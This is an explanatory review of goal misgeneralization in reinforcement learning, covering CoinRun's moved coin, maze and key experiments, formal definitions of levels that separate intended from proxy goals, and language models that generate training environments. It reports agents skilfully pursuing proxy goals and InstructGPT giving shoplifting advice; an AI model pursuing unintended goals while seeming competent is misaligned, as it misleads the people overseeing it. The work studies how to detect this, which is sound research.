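# Language models as designers of environment variations for testing what goals reinforcement-learning agents have learned

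## Goal misgeneralization and how agents are tested for it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when this training has gone well. It means that in a new situation the agent still acts with skill, but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Researchers test for this by changing the environment and watching where the agent goes. In the best-known cases, people designed the changes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write game levels and whole environments as code, so they might also be able to design these tests.

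### One game and its vocabulary

Most of the terms can be explained with one small game, CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It is a platform game in the style of Sonic the Hedgehog but much simpler. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are deadly obstacles: saws, pacing enemies and chasms. One attempt is called an episode, and it ends when the character takes the coin, dies or has used up 1,000 time steps. At every step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture centred on the character and picks a move. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick moves, here a neural network that takes the picture as input. The agent is rewarded only for taking the coin, and the reward is 10 in the version that later work on goals uses.

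The training algorithm runs the agent through many episodes and adjusts the network's weights so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more probable. This procedure uses only images, moves and rewards and makes no reference to coins, so any policy that earns the rewards will do.

A CoinRun level is one course with its own platforms, gaps and enemies. A program generates each level from a random number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The program draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then sets how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues used this method, called procedural generation, because agents tended to memorize the levels they trained on and often failed badly on new ones.

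OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much worse their agents did on new levels. The better of their two basic network designs, trained on 100 levels, solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, it solved 98% of both training and new levels. An agent in that setting sees roughly two million levels, each exactly once, according to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the work.

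Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) then built Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, the first of which was CoinRun. In every game, agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could cope with new ones at all, according to OpenAI's release post, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), and in some games the gap in performance between old and new levels closed only at around 10,000. One experiment illustrated why so many levels were needed. Agents that always played the same sequence of levels became competent on the first several, but when the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

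All of this measured competence, meaning whether an agent could still reach the coin in a level it had never seen. By 2018, agents in CoinRun nearly always could.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. Then they changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent could still get through levels, but it generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end.

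An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by accident, using a coin the agent could not see. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin had at least a little influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found nearly identical scores whether the coin was visible or not. The two groups differ on whether the coin had any influence left, but both found that a policy that reliably reached the coin in training mostly does not steer towards it once it is moved.

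Taking the coin is the intended goal, which the designers reward and want the agent to pursue in new levels too. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal. The coin always lay at the end, and this misleading correlation meant that both goals led to the same behaviour in every training level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues a proxy goal, although its training reward was correct. "Pursues" describes only behaviour here, since Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent or desire a goal.

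Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it could not have reached the coin, its failure to get it is weak evidence about its goal. This requirement is easily met in CoinRun, since an agent that can cross a whole level can presumably reach most coins halfway along it. In other environments it can be hard to check.

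Goal misgeneralization can be confused with two other failures. One is capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. In CoinRun, such an agent would fall into a chasm or get stuck against a crate. Shah and colleagues produced a clear example in a 3D environment by turning an agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck in one place. Scores may not distinguish capability failure from goal misgeneralization, since an agent that dies early and one that runs past the coin both earn 0. The difference matters because an incompetent agent usually scores near zero, while one that skilfully does the wrong thing can incur large penalties. This happened in the same 3D environment when the agent kept following a partner that led it to the wrong places.

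A wrongly specified reward can also produce behavior that looks like goal misgeneralization. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for distance covered to the right, hoping that this would get the character to the coin. An agent that ran past a moved coin would then earn the full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward itself. Researchers call this specification gaming. In the real CoinRun, the agent gets no reward for running past the coin. Scoring the bad episode with the training reward is therefore a simple way to tell the two failures apart. A high score suggests a faulty reward, and a low score from a competent agent suggests goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe this as the difference between incorrect and underspecified feedback. Every reward in CoinRun's training was correct, but none of the training levels separated the coin from the end of the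 level.

### Two conditions, and how little they rule out

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise, the agent memorizes sequences of moves, and a new level causes a capability failure instead. Second, a proxy must be correlated with the intended goal in training but not at test time.

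Cobbe and colleagues gave Procgen varied levels to stop agents from memorizing them, and it worked. The variety also produced agents skilled enough to run to the wrong place. An agent trained on 100 levels fails in a third of new levels even when the coin is in its usual place, so it is a much poorer candidate for goal misgeneralization than one trained on 100,000 levels.

Langosco and colleagues call the two conditions "by no means sufficient" for goal misgeneralization. The conditions are also easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. Which goal the agent learns depends on which rule is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. This plausibly explains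 CoinRun, where the view is centred on the character, so in a long level the coin appears only late, while "keep going right" is usable from the first step. But this explanation comes after the fact. Nobody could have predicted the result from the two conditions alone, because they also hold in many environments where the agent may well learn the intended goal.

Four years later, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how agents will generalize from their training history. They offer a predictive model, but only for one small maze world. In other environments, researchers have to test an agent to find out which goal it has learned.

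### Why new random levels do not help

Procgen can produce as many new levels as anyone wants, but they will not expose an agent that has learned the wrong goal, because the generator varies only some features of the game. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues list these as the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. The list does not include the coin's position at the far right, which is part of the game's description.

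A little arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose a generator puts the coin somewhere other than the end in a fraction ε of its levels, and testers draw n levels independently. The chance that their test contains no such level is

(1 − ε)^n.

If one level in a thousand were an exception, a test of 1,000 levels would miss every exception about 37% of the time, and a test of 10,000 levels almost never would. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each CoinRun score in the 2018 paper over 10,000 episodes, which is enough to catch exceptions that rare. But CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far wall, so no test drawn from it will include an exception, however many levels it uses. The 98% success rate on unseen levels could equally come from an agent that pursues the coin or one that heads for the wall. Testing on levels held back from training does not change this if they come from the same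 generator.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported that generated levels prevent overfitting to particular levels but can lead to overfitting "on a higher level", to the distribution of levels that the generator produces. The study was about performance, particularly on human-designed levels, rather than goals. Langosco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about goals, that Procgen's diversity alone does not prevent misgeneralization and "diversity of a different sort is needed". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found goal misgeneralization again in procedurally generated grid-worlds when agents were trained by domain randomization, the standard practice of drawing training environments at random.

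The different sort of diversity comes from separating factors that were linked in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training sets in which two factors never vary independently, and tests that combine values the agent has encountered separately but never together. The moved coin can be read as such a test, since the agent has encountered coins and the middle of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. The survey also explains why researchers did not routinely run these tests. In an environment that exposes only a seed, the researcher cannot directly control the features of the level it generates. Measuring generalization along one factor is then "impossible without significant effort", because someone must either label the finished levels or take the generator apart. Of the 55 environments the survey counts, 21 rely on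 this kind of generation at least in part.

Still, programming effort cannot fully explain why Cobbe and colleagues did not test CoinRun agents with the coin moved. The 2018 paper that introduced the game also contains a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random across the platforms. They made it as a harder exploration game and trained separate agents on it. They could have moved the coin in CoinRun too, but had no reason to suspect that an agent trained on that game might be pursuing something else.

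### Who thinks of the test

In the classic experiments, people suspected a particular proxy before they built the test. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the paper by Langosco and colleagues, conceived its CoinRun demonstration. Two more of the paper's environments implement proposals that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had published earlier on the AI Alignment Forum. In each case, the researchers arranged the training levels so that pursuing the suspected proxy would earn reward, then built a level that would reveal whether the agent was pursuing it. This is enough to prove that the failure exists, but it provides no procedure for inspecting an agent whose proxy nobody has guessed.

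Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, which therefore provide little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. They found only two cases "in the wild", and one of those is doubtful. They also note that the main difficulty with diversity as a remedy is having to anticipate all the relevant kinds of it before deployment. Testing has the same difficulty. Training always holds countless features fixed, and people never notice most of them. One of their suggestions for further work is to vary such features systematically and estimate what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization.

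Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, with a new maze in every episode, and then offered each agent two objects at once. The 4 colours and 6 shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and they tested every pair 100 times. The agents' choices were largely consistent, as scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did. The study provides direct evidence about goals, but it used only one toy world and trained each agent only once.

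Brown and Young could search exhaustively because they had built their world out of two attributes and so had a full list of what could vary. Nobody has such a list for a platform game with saws, crates, walls and backgrounds, let alone for anything larger. Someone has to notice that the coin never moves and decide that it is worth moving. In the classic tests, that person already had a proxy in mind. Could a language model, given an environment's code and a description of the task, design tests for proxies that nobody has named?

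## Which changes separate the intended goal from a proxy goal

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's proxy goal, but thousands of new arrangements of platforms and enemies did not. A person or language model designing such tests needs a way to tell in advance which changes can expose a proxy. That depends on both the intended goal and the particular proxy the agent may have learned.

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They define when a single level separates two goals, then use that definition to describe a move from training to deployment.

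### Distinguishing levels

Here θ is a level and π is a policy. R is the reward function for the intended goal. P is the reward function for a proxy goal that the agent might turn out to pursue, and it is not used in training.

V_R(π, θ) stands for the return that policy π can expect in level θ under R. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

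Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an agent does best by reaching the reward quickly. V_P(π, θ) is the same sum with the proxy's rewards.

A level is non-distinguishing if

argmax_π V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, θ).

The left-hand side is the set of policies that are best for the proxy in this level, and the right-hand side is the set of policies that are best for the intended goal. The symbol ⊆ means that every policy in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly therefore also gets the best possible score on the intended goal. Training in such a level doesn't discourage the agent from pursuing the proxy, and a tester can't tell from the score that it is doing so.

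A level is C-distinguishing, for a chosen number C ≥ 0, if some policy π that is best for the proxy has

V_R(π, θ) < max V_R(π′, θ) − C,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. In words, an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best return on the intended goal by more than C. The full name in the paper is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because several policies can tie for best on the proxy and only one of them has to do badly. The comparison also runs in one direction only. It makes no difference whether perfect pursuit of the intended goal would cost the agent something on the proxy.

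Every level belongs to one class or the other when C = 0, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither, because following the proxy lowers the agent's reward in them by too little to count. Earlier work had no such threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. C makes the cutoff explicit, although someone still has to choose its value.

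The last definition concerns whole collections of levels. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift consists of a training distribution, a deployment distribution, the constant C and two probabilities with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. A level is C-distinguishing with probability α in training and β in deployment, and is otherwise non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then almost never meets a level that separates the goals until after training. In the environments that Langosco and colleagues built, α was 0. The definition does not cover levels that fall between the two classes, which is a problem for one of the examples below.

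*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a related notion, goal-environment ambiguity, and proves only that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. All of these definitions sort levels by whether the difference between goals could show in an agent's behavior, but none predicts which goal the agent will learn.

### A corridor with six squares

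A small maze, a corridor of six squares numbered 0 to 5 from left to right, illustrates the definitions. Square 0 is the corner, and a mouse starts on square 3. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for taking the cheese, and the proxy goal "go to the corner" gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse gets there. The discount factor is 0.9.

When the cheese is on square 5, two moves to the right, a mouse that goes straight there receives its reward on the second move, for a return of 0.9. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9. In general, the best return is γ^(d−1), where d is the number of moves on the shortest route to the cheese.

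Another mouse might walk to the corner first and then fetch the cheese. It does just as well on the proxy goal, since the corner gives a reward only once, and it reaches the cheese on its eighth move for a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Both mice pursue the corner perfectly but lose different amounts of return on the intended goal, which is why the definition includes the word "possibly".

Suppose the cheese is instead on square 1, which is also two moves from the start but lies on the only route to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese on its second move and gets 0.9, the most any policy can get. This level therefore can't distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner, even though the cheese is no longer in the corner.

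This holds only if the episode continues after the mouse takes the cheese. In the maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the episode ends there. The mouse then can't reach the corner, so every policy scores 0 on the proxy and ties for best, including one that goes right and never touches the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing under the formal definition. But a trained agent that heads for the corner would still take the cheese and get a perfect score. When placing the cheese, a tester should also work out what such an agent would pick up on its way, because the formal classification does not show this.

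Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat adding a wall, removing a wall and moving the mouse's starting square as edits that preserve a level's class, and moving the cheese as one that can change it. The exception is a wall that cuts off the cheese. Every policy then scores 0 on the intended goal, so all of them count as best and the level can't show which goal an agent learned. In their experiments, they ignored such cases and counted any level with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing, which they call approximately correct.

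If a tester repaints the walls but leaves the cheese in the corner, the best policies for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner stay the same, so the repainted level separates these two goals no better than the original. But suppose the wall behind the cheese was green in every training level, and the agent learned to look for green. For the pair "cheese" and "green wall", painting the wall at the other end green gives a distinguishing level. Moving the cheese together with its green wall does not, although that change would reveal an agent that heads for the corner.

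No change is a good test in itself. Moving the cheese and repainting the walls are both reward-irrelevant, because the mouse gets 1 for the cheese wherever it lies and whatever colour the walls are. The original reward therefore still scores the new level correctly, but the change may not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Scores can also vary between levels. Cheese five moves away yields a discounted return of at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so a tester has to compare the agent's return with the best possible return in the same level.

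### Moved goals and recoloured goals

In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to break the misleading correlation, which took little code. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and let the coin fall there until it landed on something solid.

Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent that runs past it is going right or going to the tall wall at the end, because both proxies lead to the same behaviour in that test. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. An agent that pursued the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Their agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. This level could not have distinguished pursuing the coin from pursuing the wall if the coin had still been there.

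The same agent had a second network component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions where the character was touching the wall, before it had passed through. Seeing a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. One training run had therefore produced different proxies in the policy and the critic, and a tester who guessed only one would have described the agent wrongly.

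For their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching the corner (the proxy goal) had always meant reaching the cheese (the intended goal) during training, so moving the cheese separates the two goals.

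*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar case, a small grid with the goal in the top right corner and a strip of deadly lava in a fixed spot. The test levels move both the goal and the lava. This makes a failure harder to interpret than in the cheese maze, since the agent could have learned either a fixed place or a fixed way round the lava. The case study was meant to show an alternative to such tests, in which the policy is a decision tree that a person can read directly, but most reinforcement-learning agents don't have policies that are this easy to read.

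In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the reward, a yellow diagonal line, at a random spot, so the agent had to find it by sight rather than by position. At test time they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went for the gem (89% of the time, n = 102, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line). If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, the proxy goal is "go to the yellow object". The two goals matched in training because the line was always yellow, and changing the objects' appearance separates them.

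A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found that the original line and gem are slightly different shades of yellow, so the agent was not matching an exact colour. For cleaner comparisons, the researchers drew new lines and gems in the eight colours made by turning red, green and blue each fully on or off. They also paired a yellow line with an object the agent could not see, which it stepped on about 20% of the time on its way to the line. If accidents were about as common in the original experiment, they cannot account for the 89% found there.

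These accidents have the same cause as the cheese on square 1. An object placed at random sometimes lands on a path the agent would have taken anyway, so the agent's behavior in that level is weak evidence of its goal. For this reason, the CoinRun experiments needed an invisible coin as a baseline, and mazes with the red line in the way had to be left out. A language model could avoid such levels by placing objects deliberately, if it works out the agent's route under both the proxy goal and the intended goal.

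### Keys, shields and trees

Langosco and colleagues adapted another Procgen game, Heist, into a maze called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys by touching them, and it opens a chest by touching it while carrying a key, which uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and an agent that collected all of them did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

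Here the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The scarcity of keys creates the misleading correlation, and changing the ratio of objects breaks it. In principle, one surplus key in an out-of-the-way spot would be enough to separate the two goals, but doubling the keys makes the detours longer and the failure easier to see. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a similar confusion of means and ends in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, but in reward functions that are themselves wrong.

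How much value an agent loses through detours depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent holds a key and stands two moves from the last chest, but first spends ten extra moves collecting useless keys. With γ = 0.9, the chest is then worth about 0.31 to it instead of 0.9. Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, which reduces the value only from 0.999 to 0.989. If C is 0.1, the same layout is distinguishing at γ = 0.9 but falls in neither class at γ = 0.999. (This assumes that the proxy still gives some reward for chests. If it rewarded only keys, an agent could stop after the last key and never open the chest.) Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels, and described their sorting of these levels as approximate. The division into two classes fits the cheese mazes much better.

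Monster Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues designed, separates the intended goal from a proxy goal without any change to the level. The 14-by-14 grid contains five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, but if it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield instead. Shields give no direct reward. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

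The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters in that time, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically to each other, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random. The agent trained in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than these two, but it did not ignore apples. An agent can therefore pursue a proxy goal partially, which a test that only records "apple" or "shield" on a single trial would miss.

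The experiment changed episode length, but the absence of monsters broke the correlation. A tester who understood this could presumably have seen the same preference sooner by starting a 25-step episode with no monsters. A tester who knew only that training episodes were short might have tried longer ones as a routine check and found the failure without any theory about shields.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and keeps learning without episodes or resets. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. By Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% with nine trees left, 22% with five and 9% with one, but one in a million with none.

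While the agent was still clumsy, there were usually ten trees, and chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it wiped out the trees in most of the 256 copies of the grid and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. In runs where the minimum growth rate was zero, the trees never returned. The proxy is "chop as fast as possible", and the misleading correlation is that trees were plentiful as long as the agent was bad at chopping them. The agent broke this correlation by improving. Restraint takes little skill, so the researchers' reading seems better than the alternative that the agent had simply not yet learned to chop sustainably, which would make this a capability failure.

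They also directly measured how strongly the agent went after trees. They put between one and ten trees on the grid, ran each saved policy 100 times with each number of trees, and scored the results on a scale where roughly 0 means the agent moves at random and 1 means it always goes for a tree. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still went after trees when only one to three were left. Much later, its score was near 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply starting at seven.

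In these measurements every felled tree grew back at once, so chopping as fast as possible was the best strategy. This makes the levels non-distinguishing by the definitions above. They were still informative because the researchers compared the agent's behaviour across different numbers of trees and did not rely on whether it lost reward. A level where pursuing the proxy loses no reward can therefore still be useful in a test that examines what the agent does, though not in one that looks only at scores.

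Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that they had only prompted, without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables in an arithmetic expression and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. With none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", as if it had to ask at least once before answering. Testing only larger numbers of unknowns would have missed this fault, so choosing the right feature to vary does not guarantee a useful test.

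### A partner that goes the wrong way

Shah and colleagues came across the remaining example rather than building it for the purpose. In a 3D world with obstacles, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which is random and unknown to it at the start. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that always visited the spheres in the correct order, then dropped out at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once it was alone.

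For the test, the researchers kept the partner in the world throughout and varied how it moved. One version, the "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring far lower than a random policy would have. The agent's observations include its past rewards, so in principle it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring.

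The proxy goal is "follow the partner", which fit the intended goal in training because the partner was always right. Following itself was never rewarded, but the network was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to its own, which may have made the partner an especially easy feature to use. To separate the two goals, only the partner's behaviour has to change, and the terrain, the spheres and the reward can stay the same.

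### The examples side by side

All seven examples in the table are direct evidence about goals, because researchers trained agents on a correct reward and then observed what the agents pursued in new circumstances. CoinRun, the two mazes and Keys and Chests come from Langosco and colleagues, and the other three come from Shah and colleagues. The column for the smallest change lists the least that should be enough to separate the intended goal from the proxy, which is sometimes less than the researchers changed.

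| Example | Proxy goal | Misleading correlation | Smallest change that breaks it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right | The coin always lies at the right-hand end | Put the coin where the character would not pass anyway | Position |
| Maze with cheese | Go to the top right corner | The cheese always lies in that corner | Put the cheese off the route to the corner | Position |
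| Maze with yellow line | Go to the yellow object | The line is always yellow | Offer a red line and a yellow gem | Appearance |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | Keys are scarce, so each one opens a chest | Add a key that no chest needs | Ratio of objects |
| Partner in a 3D world | Follow the partner | The partner always takes the correct order | Let the partner take a wrong order | Another agent's behaviour |
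| Monster Gridworld | Collect shields at all times | Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps | Let the episode run on after the monsters are gone | Episode length |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop as fast as possible | Trees are plentiful while the agent is clumsy | Leave only a few trees standing | Number of objects, which the agent itself reduces |

Langosco and colleagues instead sort their cases by the type of proxy, which can be a direction, a location, an ambiguous visual feature, or a means to the intended goal. That order is natural for explaining what went wrong, but sorting by the kind of change is more useful for designing a test, because a tester can edit a position or a ratio but not a proxy.

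The table also shows how much of an environment a generator must be able to change. A program that draws level maps can move the coin and add keys. It can't lengthen the episode, which is usually set outside the map, and it can't send the partner the wrong way, because separate code controls the partner's route. Only a generator with access to the whole environment program could produce every change in the table. With that access, it could also damage the reward, which a map-drawing program can't do.

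Seven examples are too few to show which kinds of change matter most. Researchers built six of the seven on purpose, and position may come first just because it was the easiest thing to think of.

### When the reward does not settle which answer is wrong

In six of these examples, there is little doubt about what the agent should have done. Moving the coin to the middle of a level, for instance, does not change the reward for taking it. The yellow line example is ambiguous because the rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line. The test level contains a yellow object of another shape and a line of another color, and the training reward does not determine which of them should be rewarded.

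Langosco and colleagues count their result as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* has the same condition. If the designers had wanted the agent to collect yellow things, the 89% would be a success rate.

The formal definitions take R as given in every level, including the test level, so whoever applies them must first decide whether the line or the gem earns the reward. The level is distinguishing either way, but the proxy is colour if the line earns the reward and shape if the gem does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume a reliable reward for the true goal in distinguishing levels. They add that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, and that future methods might treat the goal as undecided there.

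Their own variant of this maze avoids the difficulty. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. When the cheese and the dish are in different places, the cheese is clearly the intended goal because the reward was always for cheese. To make the agent more likely to pursue the dish, they encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. This gives a clean test, but the environment is rather contrived.

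The same uncertainty can arise with language models. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This looks like a model trying to be informative even when the answer is harmful. But the people who rated answers during training were told to prioritize helpfulness over the other two aims, so they might have preferred this answer. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings for such answers were probably quite noisy. Shah and colleagues leave open whether this is a case of goal misgeneralization.

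This problem arises whenever a language model adds a new object to a test level. The model may have to write a reward for the yellow gem and the red line, which requires an interpretation of what the designers meant, perhaps without anyone noticing. Such levels are still useful because they can reveal which features an agent follows. But they show a preference, which counts as a failure only once the designers have said which object they wanted.

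## How language models write levels, tasks and environment code

A generator can break a misleading correlation only if it can change the part of the environment that the correlation depends on. In some systems, a language model chooses values for a fixed set of settings. In others, it writes a program that sets up a world inside an existing game engine, and in a few it writes the whole game. Most of these systems are used to train competent agents or measure their competence, and none of the studies below tested which goal an agent had learned.

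### Filling in a form

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to configure training worlds for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. Some achievements, such as collecting wood, take a few steps, but others, such as making an iron pickaxe, require a long sequence of earlier achievements, so an agent that explores by trial and error rarely gets any reward for them. Starting the agent with some of the tools makes these later achievements easier to reach.

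The prompt starts with a brief description of the game and the job. It then lists the achievements, the settings the model may change (such as the terrain, the agent's starting items and the chance of finding certain objects) and the simulator's rules, for instance that skeletons appear only in mountains. For each world, the model fills in a template with these settings and explains what the world should teach. From the second round on, the model also receives the agent's success rate for each achievement, for example 38% for collecting coal and 10% for defeating a skeleton.

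There are four rounds with four worlds each. In every round the agent trains for 120,000 steps in the generated worlds and 120,000 in the original game, where the researchers then measure its success rates. Afterwards it trains for another million steps in original Crafter, and only these count towards its score:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent. The logarithm gives rare achievements a lot of weight, so raising a success rate from 1% to 10% increases the score far more than raising it from 81% to 90%.

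An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 15.5% after the million steps alone. It scored 26.4% with 960,000 extra steps in the original game and 32.2% with the same number of extra steps in EnvGen's mixture. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from longer training and one third from the generated worlds. Average reward hardly differed between the two longer runs (12.1 and 12.6). Still, EnvGen called GPT-4 only four times in total, and its agent outscored SPRING, a system that calls GPT-4 nine times per move and scored 27.3%.

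Whoever writes the template decides which correlations the model can break. Settings for how often objects appear would be enough for Tree Gridworld, where a tester needs a level with few trees, and for Keys and Chests if the template had a separate one for each kind of object. But the model could move CoinRun's coin only if someone had added a setting for its position, and that person would already have noticed that the coin could be elsewhere. Terrain settings also cannot make a partner go to the wrong sphere.

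The feedback would not reveal the problem either. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right gets the coin in nearly every ordinary level, so a language model given the agent's success rate would presumably treat the task as mastered and move on to something else.

### Writing a program for a fixed engine

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) gave the language model more freedom. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to generate levels for Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with nine floors and 67 achievements. Each level is a short Python program that produces a new map in every episode.

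The system, Dreaming in Code, keeps an archive of levels together with the agent's success rate in each. The archive starts with four levels that the researchers prepared, on collecting coal, fighting a zombie, making a wooden pickaxe and dealing with hunger, thirst and tiredness. New levels then come about as follows:

1. The system picks a parent level. The agent must succeed in it at least half the time, and any earlier offspring must have a success rate below 25%. Among these candidates, the system favours those with high learnability.
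2. The language model receives a description of the parent, the agent's results there and in ordinary Craftax, and the rules of the game. It writes a description of the next level, with exact quantities and block types, and should make only one main change.
3. In a second call, the model turns this description into code, with similar programs as examples.
4. The agent plays the new level for a short while, and the system discards any program that doesn't compile or crashes.

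About 60% of the programs pass the last step. The system requests twelve programs at a time to fill ten places. On average it fills about seven, and it uses archived levels for the rest. The researchers don't ask the model to repair failed programs, because they found that repair took more computation than it was worth.

In one early level, the agent started with workstations, extra equipment and plenty of resources nearby, which made iron armour easier to craft. Once the agent was good at this level, the model wrote a new level based on it that removed much of the help and added to the goal.

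At least a fifth of the training always takes place in ordinary Craftax. After two billion steps, the researchers tested the agents on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game. The mean return was 48.55, about 17% higher than the 41.59 of the strongest comparison. That was the same kind of agent trained on ordinary Craftax without any curriculum, so the established methods that choose among random seeds had not improved on it. The new agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, against 15% for the best comparison, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no comparison agent did. Training took the same number of steps but about 32 hours instead of 9 on the same hardware.

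The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal, not the world or the rules | 42.82 |
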